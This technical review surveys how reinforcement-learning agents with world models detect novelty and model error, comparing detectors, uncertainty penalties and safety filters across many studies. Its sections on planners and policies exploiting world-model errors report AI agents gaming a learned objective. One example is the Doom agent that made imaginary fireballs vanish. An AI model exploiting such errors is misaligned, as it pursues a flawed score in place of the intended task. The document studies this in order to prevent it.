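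$$G = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big).$$

The first KL term measures how far the model's conclusion is from what it would assume with no information. The second measures how far it is from what the image alone suggests. The detector raises an alarm when latent surprise is greater than the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) > G.$$

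Written out as logarithms, the condition is easier to interpret:

$$\mathbb{E}_q \ln \frac{q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z_t \mid h_t)} > \mathbb{E}_q \ln \frac{q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)}{p(z_t \mid h_0)}.$$

The left side measures how much the image adds to the history, and the right side measures how much it adds to an empty memory. In a familiar world, the history already predicts most of the image, so the left side should be smaller. After a novelty, the history is misleading, so the image adds more to it.

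Zollicoffer and colleagues derive a guarantee that familiar observations stay below the bound only for a perfectly specified model with zero surprise, and only if the image is informative on average. They acknowledge that the bound can also fail without novelty, because KL divergences do not add up like distances. In MiniGrid, the world of square tiles, surprise was above the bound early in training, so the detector would have flagged everything. As training continued, the average surprise fell below the bound and stayed there.

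### The bound at a door

The numbers in this example are invented. A latent variable records whether a door is open. With no information, the model gives "open" a probability of 0.5. The agent has just used the right key, so the model gives "open" a probability of 0.95 based on the history. Based on an image alone, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever state the image shows.

| | Door opens | Door stays shut | Door stays shut, but the memory overrules the image |
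|---|---|---|---|
| "Open", from history and image | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "Open", from history only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Open", from image only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latent surprise | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| KL from "neither" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| KL from "image only" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Bound $G$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | −1.50 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | Yes |

Surprise is zero, well below the bound, when the door opens as predicted. If the door stays shut and the model accepts the image, surprise rises to 2.65 nats and triggers the alarm.

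In the last column, the model relies so heavily on its history that it infers the door is open even though the image shows it shut. Latent surprise alone does not reveal this hallucination. But the image-only distribution differs greatly from the model's inference, which makes the bound negative. A KL divergence is never negative, so the detector always raises an alarm in this case.

The bound cannot detect an error that the encoder makes without the memory. If the encoder gives lava the code for floor even when the memory is empty, all the distributions except "neither" agree on floor. The scores then look like those for the door that opened normally.

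### Two rival scores

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the bound with PP-Mare, the average pixel difference between the pictures decoded from the predicted and inferred latents:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\hat x^{(i)}_{\text{prior}} - \hat x^{(i)}_{\text{posterior}}\big|$$

Because neither picture is the camera image, the results for PP-Mare cannot settle how well plain reconstruction error works.

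The other competing method, Danesh and Fern's recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), does not use the agent's world model. It is a network with a memory, trained to predict the distribution of each value in the next observation. Its inputs include a fraction between 0 and 1. Given 0.9, it returns the level that the next value should stay below 90% of the time. Random fractions therefore produce random samples of the next value. For longer forecasts, the network feeds its own predictions back in, so errors can accumulate.

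The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these samples and the real value. The detector tracks unusually high scores with a cumulative sum like the one described earlier. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million normal steps, used an ensemble of five networks and tuned its thresholds for each environment. Unlike PP-Mare, RIQN compares its forecasts directly with the real observation.

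### Results in 41 altered worlds

The researchers trained DreamerV2 agents in MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. They then tested the agents, without retraining, in 41 altered versions of these environments. The changes included disabled enemies, longer limbs, stickier floors and noisy cameras. The table gives the AUROC for ten of these versions. The paper labels its own method "KL Bound" in these results, but the AUROC comes from latent surprise alone, without the bound.

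| Change | Latent surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: door no longer opens | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| MiniGrid: lava near the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| Kangaroo: player moved to another floor | 0.787 | 0.281 | 0.541 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | 0.962 | 0.678 | 0.272 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 0.573 | 0.407 | 0.883 |
| Humanoid: strong image noise | ≥ 0.99 | 0.372 | 0.982 |
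| Humanoid: smaller increase in friction | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.549 |
| Walker: larger increase in friction | ≥ 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.722 |
| Quadruped: smaller increase in joint damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Quadruped: larger increase in joint damping | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 |

Latent surprise had a higher AUROC than PP-Mare in 36 of the 41 tests. The two methods tied at 0.99 or above in three, and PP-Mare did better in the lava test and the test with the smaller increase in friction for the humanoid. These results favour latent surprise as a general signal, but neither score detected the changes in the quadruped's joints. The stiffer joints may have produced movements that the model already predicted with similar errors.

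When the noise was weak, RIQN had a higher AUROC than latent surprise for all four bodies, while PP-Mare ranged from 0.363 to 0.645. Latent surprise probably missed weak noise because the encoder removes it before the latents are compared, just as it removes other detail that the model can't predict. RIQN receives the noise as part of the observation it is meant to match. Strong noise disrupts the latent state itself, and latent surprise detected it well.

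Latent surprise clearly succeeds on the broken door, where only the dynamics changed. It does less well on lava, where it reached only 0.732. Zollicoffer and colleagues had found no threshold on reconstruction error that separated the lava world from the familiar one, and moving from pixels to latents did not solve the problem of detecting a small, dangerous object.

The policy's uncertainty was only weakly related to surprise throughout training, so a monitor that measured only that uncertainty would probably have missed many of the changes. The policy's uncertainty about which action to take can apparently stay low even when the world model is badly wrong.

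### Short delays and false alarms

A detector's false alarm rate depends on where it sets its threshold, so this rate tests the bound itself. The bound raised alarms on at most 1% of normal steps in every environment. PP-Mare did almost as well, with rates of up to 4%. RIQN averaged 31% on the Atari games and 27.5% on the simulated bodies, and reached 52% in MiniGrid.

The researchers tuned PP-Mare's threshold separately for each environment, with values ranging from 0.5 for two Atari games to 7 for the walker. An operator could not tune it for an unknown novelty. The bound needs no tuned threshold, which may matter more in practice than a small difference in AUROC.

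Average delay is harder to interpret, because frequent false alarms shorten it. RIQN detected the larger increase in damping on a simulated cartpole after 1.66 steps, compared with 25 for the bound. But its AUROC for that change was 0.520, and its false alarm rate in that environment was 68%. A detector that fired at random on 68% of steps would have an average delay of about half a step.

The bound took 90 and 113 steps to detect the changes in the quadruped's damping. A detector that fires at random on 1% of steps runs for 99 steps on average before its first alarm. The bound's AUROCs here were about 0.51, close to chance, so these alarms may have been accidental too.

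PP-Mare detected the change faster than the bound in all four friction tests. For the humanoid with the smaller increase in friction, it needed 17 steps while the bound needed 60, and its AUROC was also higher. Pixels may therefore be useful when a change alters how a body moves, as long as both decoded pictures include the body.

Both scores that use the world model required much less computation than RIQN, which calculates a separate score for every value in the observation. The bound ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on the Atari games and 1,300 times as fast on the simulated bodies.

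### Different models and limited experience

The bound's good results depend partly on the type of world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted the bound to IRIS, a transformer-based world model, and tested it on the Atari game Freeway.

| Change in Freeway | DreamerV2, AUROC | IRIS, AUROC | IRIS, delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible cars | ≥ 0.99 | 0.771 | 8.35 |
| Black cars | ≥ 0.99 | 0.876 | 2.83 |
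| Frozen cars | 0.985 | 0.681 | 13.4 |

DreamerV2's average detection delay was at most 0.01 steps for all three changes. IRIS still had a low false alarm rate, but it detected the changes later and separated them less clearly from normal play. The researchers suggest that its training had covered some states of the game poorly. Because IRIS is organised differently, they also had to invent substitutes for the empty memory and the missing image, which may partly explain the weaker results. A version of PP-Mare on a diffusion model reached at least 0.977 for all three changes.

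Training coverage also affects what a detector flags as novel. In the disabled-goal test described earlier, where the detector flagged the back of a door, latent surprise had an accuracy of 0.49 before the agent received wider training. PP-Mare and RIQN did worse, at 0.46 and 0.21. The researchers counted a step as novel only if it involved the disabled goal, so the alarm at the door counted as a mistake, even though the model had rarely received such an image.

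### Ignoring a sensor that disagrees

A detector is useful only if the agent can act on what it detects. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) presents WISER, a method that uses a world model's errors to decide which observations an agent should ignore. WISER has one version for agents with several sensors and another for agents with a single camera.

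With several sensors, WISER looks for the combination that gives the lowest latent surprise. Five sensors have 31 possible combinations, and each further sensor roughly doubles the number, so WISER first ranks the sensors by the surprise each gives alone and uses the ranking to decide which to switch off. During training, it hides random sensors so that the model learns to work with missing inputs. Otherwise, switching off a faulty sensor would itself increase the surprise.

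The researchers tested WISER on DreamerV3 agents in a driving simulator and navigation tasks. They added faults such as noise, glare and delayed images, but always left at least one sensor intact. WISER generally maintained higher rewards than an ordinary agent, an agent trained with Gaussian noise, and an agent trained with some sensors hidden but no way to choose among them. Delayed images reduced all the agents' rewards. They may be harder to reject than noisy images because they are real views of the road.

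The single-camera version uses plain reconstruction error, except that the model decodes the image with an empty memory so that the history cannot fill in missing parts of the scene. If the average error exceeds its normal mean by more than five standard deviations, WISER tries to clean the image by decoding it again with the history. If the cleaned image also fails the test, the agent ignores it and continues from the predicted latent.

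In a four-lane driving task, this method achieved higher rewards than the ordinary agent, a standard noise filter and a world model designed to suppress noise. This supports using reconstruction error to detect badly corrupted images. Such images usually differ from familiar ones over much of the frame, so they can raise the average error far more than a single lava tile does.

In its appendix, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests two other ways to decide when to reject an image. One uses latent surprise, and the other uses a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives the average driving reward when 75% of the images were corrupted.

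| Corruption | Latent surprise | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 |
| Occlusion | 276 | 484 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 |
| Brightness and contrast jitter | 72 | −466 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |

The classifier did much better than latent surprise on occlusion and on the noise it had been trained to recognise. It did badly on the other three faults, where latent surprise still produced positive rewards. Rewards varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations from about 130 to 630, so the smaller differences mean little. Even so, the results generally favour latent surprise when engineers cannot predict the fault and a trained classifier when they can.

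WISER also improved video generated by Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large diffusion world model. The researchers corrupted 75% of a video in which a robot arm pours a drink, and rejected frames that differed too much from a frame the model had generated from the previous one. This difference is a prediction error, although the researchers call it a measure of reconstruction quality. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810 on this one scene.

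An agent that rejects surprising observations will reject some correct ones. If a door that used to open now stays shut, the camera image is surprising because the world has changed. An agent that ignores the image will continue as if the door were open, and its predicted latents will become a hallucination that no camera image corrects. Low surprise means that a sensor agrees with the model, so it is useful evidence of a working sensor only while the model is right.

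The researchers designed WISER mainly for sensor faults and suggest that a vehicle could respond cautiously, for example by pulling over. They also tried a few changes to the world itself in Crafter, a survival game, where they made some cows attack like zombies. Choosing among different representations of the game improved the agent's scores there too. However, they describe these experiments as outside their main scope, and all the representations came from the same game rather than independent sensors.

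### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

The studies so far test different agents with different changes, so their results are hard to compare. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on the same simulated lunar lander. The detectors received only eight numbers describing the lander's position, movement and contact with the ground, and no images. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies.

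One of the detectors was an autoencoder that used reconstruction error. Its average AUROC was 0.705, which placed it fifth of the eight, and it was not the best detector for any anomaly. A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) came first with 0.874. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action. Several networks each produce a range of possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the real state to the closest of them:

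$$\text{score}_t = \min_{m,k} \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $m$ identifies the network and $k$ the sample. Taking the minimum keeps the score low if even one sample is close to what happened.

One of the detectors that led at least one category computed statistics such as averages and trends over a short period. Another, kernel density estimation, measured how common similar inputs were in the normal flights.

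| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Statistics over time | 0.999 |
| Missing readings | Statistics over time | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Statistics over time | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 |
| Engine command stuck | Density | 0.919 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 |
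| Movements scaled up for one action only | PEDM | 0.636 |

Sensor faults were easy to detect from the readings alone. The density detector was also best for the stuck engine, though probably because the lander soon flew to unusual places rather than because the detector responded to the fault itself. PEDM was best when the same action began to have a different effect. It still had difficulty with delayed readings and with a change that affected only one action, so conditioning on the action does not guarantee detection.

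PEDM's performance also depended on the size of the change. Its AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues made each movement 15% larger and 0.927 when they made it 2.2 times as large. A ranking of detectors can therefore depend on how severe the researchers make their anomalies.

They also found that comparing scores from before and after a change can be misleading, because some scores rise during a normal flight as descending gives way to landing. One detector, which measured how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when they compared altered steps with earlier normal ones, but it also reached 0.812 on flights with no anomaly. Its average fell to 0.539 when they compared each altered step with the same time step in a normal flight. All the AUROC values in the table use this stricter comparison. The robot arm tested by Domberg and Schildbach shows why it matters,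 since its prediction error changed greatly as the arm moved from lifting the ball to holding it.

A high AUROC did not lead to fast alarms. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on held-out normal data. PEDM took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a maximum of 334, while the autoencoder took 130. For movements scaled up by a constant factor, PEDM had the best AUROC but needed 297 steps, while the statistics over time had an AUROC of 0.899 and needed only 27.

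A lower threshold would let PEDM detect anomalies faster but would cause more false alarms. To flag 95% of the altered steps, PEDM would also have to flag an average of 38% of the normal ones, and the autoencoder 67%. The autoencoder's false alarm rate for individual anomalies ranged from 3% to 95%, so reconstruction error worked well for at least one anomaly and was almost useless for another.

These results come from one policy in one environment. Reconstructing eight numbers with an autoencoder is also a different task from reconstructing a whole image with a world model, including its textures, background and small objects. The benchmark is useful evidence about when a monitor needs to consider actions, but its score of 0.705 can't be used as an estimate for reconstruction error in DreamerV3 or other image-based world models.

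## What changes when the agent plans inside the model?

The detectors tested in running agents score a step after it has happened, but an agent that plans has to choose its actions beforehand. It imagines the results of many possible action sequences, compares them and carries out the best one. Imagined moments have no camera images, so when the agent chooses, a monitor cannot compute reconstruction error on camera images, prediction error or latent surprise. The monitor can use only the planned actions, the predicted latents and whatever the model computes from them.

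Many planners carry out only the first part of a plan, then take a new image and plan again. Prediction error can show that the last forecast was wrong, but only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the first action leads onto the lava tile.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

A plan can look good because it is good or because the model's estimate of it is too high. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and that the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 3.2 on average, even though the model's errors average zero across all plans. The expected overestimate would be about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) notes that Smith and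 Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Planning can still help when some plans really are better than others. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan looks about 4.6 better than average. Half of that advantage is real and half is error.

The effect is more dangerous when the model's errors are larger in unfamiliar states. Suppose that 990 of the equally good plans stay in familiar states, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10 pass through unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 3. The model overrates the best-looking familiar plan by about 0.3 and the best-looking unfamiliar plan by about 4.6. The planner will choose an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time, although only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar.

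Correlated errors reduce the effect of selection. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of $\rho$, each error consists of a shared part with variance $\rho$ and an individual part with variance $1-\rho$. The shared part does not affect the choice, so the plan chosen from 1,000 is overrated by $3.2\sqrt{1-\rho}$ on average, which is 2.3 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 1.0 when $\rho$ is 0.9. The shared part can still be harmful. If the model draws a lava tile as floor in every rollout, comparing the plans that cross that tile will not reveal the mistake.

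Correlated errors across similar plans can also lead a planner toward plans that the model overrates. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common planning algorithm, samples action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes and samples the next batch around them. If it keeps an overrated plan, the next batch will contain many similar plans, and some may be even more overrated.

Tian and colleagues measured this with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features instead of pixels. In their Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations, and the researchers carried out the current plan after each one. The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The success rate after 60 iterations was 0.28. At iteration 10, about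 85% of the predicted cost difference between two action sequences was real, compared with 44% at iteration 20.

The main cause on Wall was faulty data. The agent in the training images moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 0.82.

More search doesn't always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a similar pattern for learned reward functions, where harder search reduced the true return on every task except one. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners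 compared overestimated their returns by about 2 at the shortest planning horizon. The paper found no evidence that combining gradient-based planning with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone, and it attributes the overestimates to the way the value estimate was trained.

### An agent that put out imaginary fireballs

A policy trained inside a world model can exploit the model's errors too. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent had to dodge fireballs in a simple version of the video game Doom. The researchers trained a world model on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained a controller entirely inside it. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which worked in the real game.

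Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

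An agent that acted at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the agents with nearly perfect scores inside the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the imaginary monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The model therefore overrated every policy, so the result at that temperature does not show exploitation alone.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that researchers had described the problem earlier, but "model exploitation" became a standard term only after this work and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another and the real environment reverses that order. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank every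 policy correctly or give them all the same value.

The theorem does not say that the wrongly ranked policies differ by much, or that a planner will find them. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal the designer will accept. The safe horizon is

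$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and reducing the error to 0.001 extends it only to about 33. Because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, one tile where the model always predicts floor but the agent always finds lava makes $\delta$ equal to 1. The guarantee then covers only two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

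### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. The agent cannot try out its plans during training, so new experience never corrects the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for an action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return inside the model cannot exceed its real return. Training then maximises a lower bound on the real return rather than an estimate inflated by model error.

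In the example with ten unfamiliar plans, a penalty of two standard deviations would subtract 6 from each unfamiliar plan's score and 0.2 from each familiar plan's score. The planner would then usually choose a familiar plan. But if the uncertainty estimate were 0.1 for all the plans, the penalty would subtract 0.2 from every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

MOPO's estimate has no such guarantee. It trains several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and uses the largest spread as $u$. In an unfamiliar state, the predicted spread is an extrapolation and can be too small. Even so, MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, the method it builds on, on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated movement, though many scores varied widely between runs. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged figure running straight ahead, and the new task was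 to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It flags a state and action as unknown when the predictions of several models differ by more than a set amount, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The imagined rollout then moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave, and receives a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting the agent take a few risky actions if it soon returns to familiar states. A strict limit may be better for a robot near a hazard.

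Newer methods keep both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts as MOReL does, but without a large negative reward. Other methods restrict the plans themselves, and *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes some that keep the search close to the training data or start it from action sequences proposed by another network.

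### Reconstruction error in an imagined future

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, found a way to use reconstruction error without a camera image. Their method, WM-VAE, extends DINO-WM with a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder trained to keep its codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the latent states of the training images rather than the images.

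During planning, DINO-WM predicts a latent state $\hat z_i$ for each step of a candidate plan, and the autoencoder reconstructs it. The cost of the plan is

$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(\hat z_i),$$

where $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the squared difference between the final predicted latent and that of an image of the goal, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared reconstruction error and $w$ is a weight. CEM then searches for the plan with the lowest cost. A plan that passes through latents the autoencoder reconstructs badly has to come closer to the goal to compensate.

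Jing and Boularias tested WM-VAE on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushed a pile of small particles, pushed a rope, or picked up and moved a cloth. They deliberately used small training sets of random actions, with 100 sequences of 20 frames for the particles, 1,000 of 20 for the rope, and 100 of 5 for the cloth. The table gives the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the objects' final shape is from the goal shape, so lower is better. A weight of 0 is ordinary DINO-WM.

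| Task | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. This is direct evidence that reconstruction error can improve a planner's choices. When the planner used the penalty in example runs, the predicted images were also closer to what happened.

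The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each value is an average over only five scenes, without error bars, and the cloth results rise and fall irregularly as the weight increases. The headline figures use the best of four weights, apparently chosen on the same scenes, a small case of the optimizer's curse. But 11 of the 12 results with a penalty are better than the result without one, so the benefit does not depend on that choice alone.

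Jing and Boularias did not measure how closely a predicted latent's reconstruction error matches its prediction error. The autoencoder receives each latent without the action that led to it, so it can flag a prediction that looks unlike the training data, but not a familiar scene that is the wrong result of the action. The prediction that the car would jump out of the hazard would probably have a low reconstruction error, because many training images showed the car outside the hazard. WM-VAE may have worked on the rope and cloth because a model with little training data tends to predict distorted latents for them.

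### Can a planner find the autoencoder's blind spots?

Once reconstruction error is part of the cost, the planner searches for plans that keep it low. Autoencoders can have low error in regions far from their training data. If such a region also seems to bring the agent closer to the goal, CEM will favour plans that lead there. Jing and Boularias did not test for this. One way would have been to run the search for longer and check whether the penalty stopped helping.

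Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) discuss the danger in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, and their penalty is also a reconstruction error. They train an autoencoder to remove noise added to short stretches of recorded observations and actions. During planning, the penalty is the squared difference between a stretch $x$ of the plan and the autoencoder's output $g(x)$. On a simulated running cheetah, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though the standard deviations were about 3,000. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it.

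Boney and colleagues acknowledge that a network meant to protect the planner could have weaknesses of its own for the planner to exploit. They argue that a denoising autoencoder avoids this because it learns the direction in which the data become more probable. For an ideal denoiser and noise with variance $\sigma^2$,

$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2 \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy data. But the penalty uses only the size of this difference, which is zero wherever the density is flat. If the data form two equal clusters around −1 and 1, an ideal denoiser leaves a point at 0 unchanged, because the two clusters pull it equally in opposite directions. The penalty there is zero even if the training data contain nothing similar. A real denoiser also has little training far from the data, where its output may not follow the formula at all. So the argument does not rule out blind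 spots, although the experiments by Boney and colleagues show that the penalty can still be useful.

The most relevant test is by Tian and colleagues, who took plans from later iterations of CEM on problems it had already solved and checked whether novelty scores could separate the plans that now failed from those that still worked. No score, including Jing and Boularias's, had an AUROC above 0.56 on Wall or 0.63 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. CEM had optimised only the predicted distance to the goal, not the novelty scores, but this was enough to make failing plans end in predicted states that looked familiar.

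A score that can't reliably identify a bad plan may still help the search, because a penalty only has to make the ranking of plans somewhat better. The poor AUROC values are therefore compatible with the improvements from WM-VAE, which Jing and Boularias measured on different tasks with much less training data.

Tian and colleagues' own penalty uses a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted latents, what the agent did to get from one to the other. The planner penalises any mismatch between this estimate and the planned actions. They call this a round-trip check, but it differs from Hansen and Wang's round-trip residual, which decodes a latent and encodes the picture again. DINO-WM predicts one latent for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions.

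The check raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. A penalty based on disagreement among five models reached 0.61 on Wall. When the agent could replan on Wall, however, ordinary CEM reached 0.88 without the check, which added only 0.01. The check also reduced the success rate of some planners that had little trouble with overrated plans, in one case from 0.67 to 0.52.

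When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but hardly changed on the other two tasks. They did not investigate why, but the drop is consistent with the planner starting to find plans that both the model and the check misjudge.

### Avoiding uncertainty and seeking it

While an agent is learning, an uncertain prediction can show where new data would be useful. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for high prediction error in the real environment, so that it would visit places the model had not yet learned. Hansen and Wang's curiosity method used a similar principle to collect data. The drawback of rewarding prediction error is that random events, such as static on a television, remain unpredictable however often the agent watches them.

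In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty both to explore and to discard unreliable rollouts. They add five small networks to DreamerV3, each trained to predict the encoder's output for the next image. The uncertainty score is the variance of the five predictions. As a random event becomes familiar, the networks learn to predict the same average, so the score should fall. The agent receives an extra reward in proportion to the score, which encourages it to explore.

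The filter works on imagined rollouts. Uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate running mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty score for each step. They flag a state if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step, and drop the rollout from the training data if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

In a simulated motorway task, the average reward after 100,000 training steps was 476 with Liu and colleagues' method, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and the distance driven was 502 metres, compared with 391. Exploration and filtering each helped on their own, and combining them worked best. The average score on six simulated movement tasks rose from 457 to 608, and the method led on four of the five Atari games tested. The researchers chose those movement tasks and games because DreamerV3 had difficulty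 with them, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

The motorway agent had a crash intensity of 3,064, compared with 2,449 for DreamerV3. It also drove 28% further, which may explain the difference, but the results do not show that filtering out uncertain rollouts reduced crashes. The study doesn't report how many of the discarded rollouts were wrong.

The filter would not work as an alarm in its current form, because its threshold depends on the other rollouts. If a robot enters an unfamiliar building and every rollout becomes equally uncertain, the running mean rises and few rollouts exceed the threshold. An alarm would need a fixed threshold set on familiar data. Developers would also have to switch off the exploration reward before deployment, or the robot would keep heading for places where its model is most uncertain.

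## Which signals can reveal that the model is wrong?

The uncertainty score that Liu and colleagues added to DreamerV3 is a form of ensemble disagreement, the spread among the forecasts of several networks trained on the same data. An agent can compute it before acting because it needs no new image. But it doesn't check the forecasts against what actually happens, as prediction error does after the agent has acted.

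| Signal | What the monitor uses | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | The forecasts of several networks | Before the action |
| Learned confidence | A network's estimate of how accurate the forecast is | Before the action |
| Change in estimated safety | The safety estimates before and after the new observation | After the action |
| Latent prediction error | The predicted latent and the inferred latent | After the action |

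### Scoring the step instead of the result

Seo and colleagues use ensemble disagreement in UNISafe, a safety filter that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces it if it seems dangerous. To detect unreliable imagined steps, UNISafe assigns an uncertainty score to the pair each step starts from, the latent $z_t$ and the action $a_t$, because a wrong step can still end in a familiar latent, as when the imagined car jumped out of the hazard.

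UNISafe trains $K$ extra networks (ten for the simulated car, five for robot arms) to predict the next latent from this pair. The networks start from different random weights. They learn similar answers for pairs that the training data cover, but nothing makes them agree on other pairs. Each network $f_k$ returns a normal distribution, whose width represents randomness in the world. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

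$$u_{t+1} = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k), \qquad H(p) = -\ln \int p(z)^2\,dz$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which grows as a distribution widens. The first term measures the width of the pooled forecasts, and the second measures the average width of the individual forecasts. Their difference is the width that comes from disagreement between the forecasts.

Suppose two networks predict a single-number latent, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 4. If both forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, they barely overlap and the score is 0.68, close to the maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) for two forecasts of equal width. If both have a standard deviation of 10, they are almost the same and the score is 0.02. The variance of the two means is 4 in both cases, so a monitor that used only this variance could not distinguish randomness from a lack of data.

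### A filter that remembers the worst step

The filter also needs to know whether an action leads towards a failure later. Let $\ell(z)$ be the output of a classifier that is negative for known failures, such as a toppled block. UNISafe combines it with an uncertainty threshold $\epsilon$ and a positive constant $\kappa$:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

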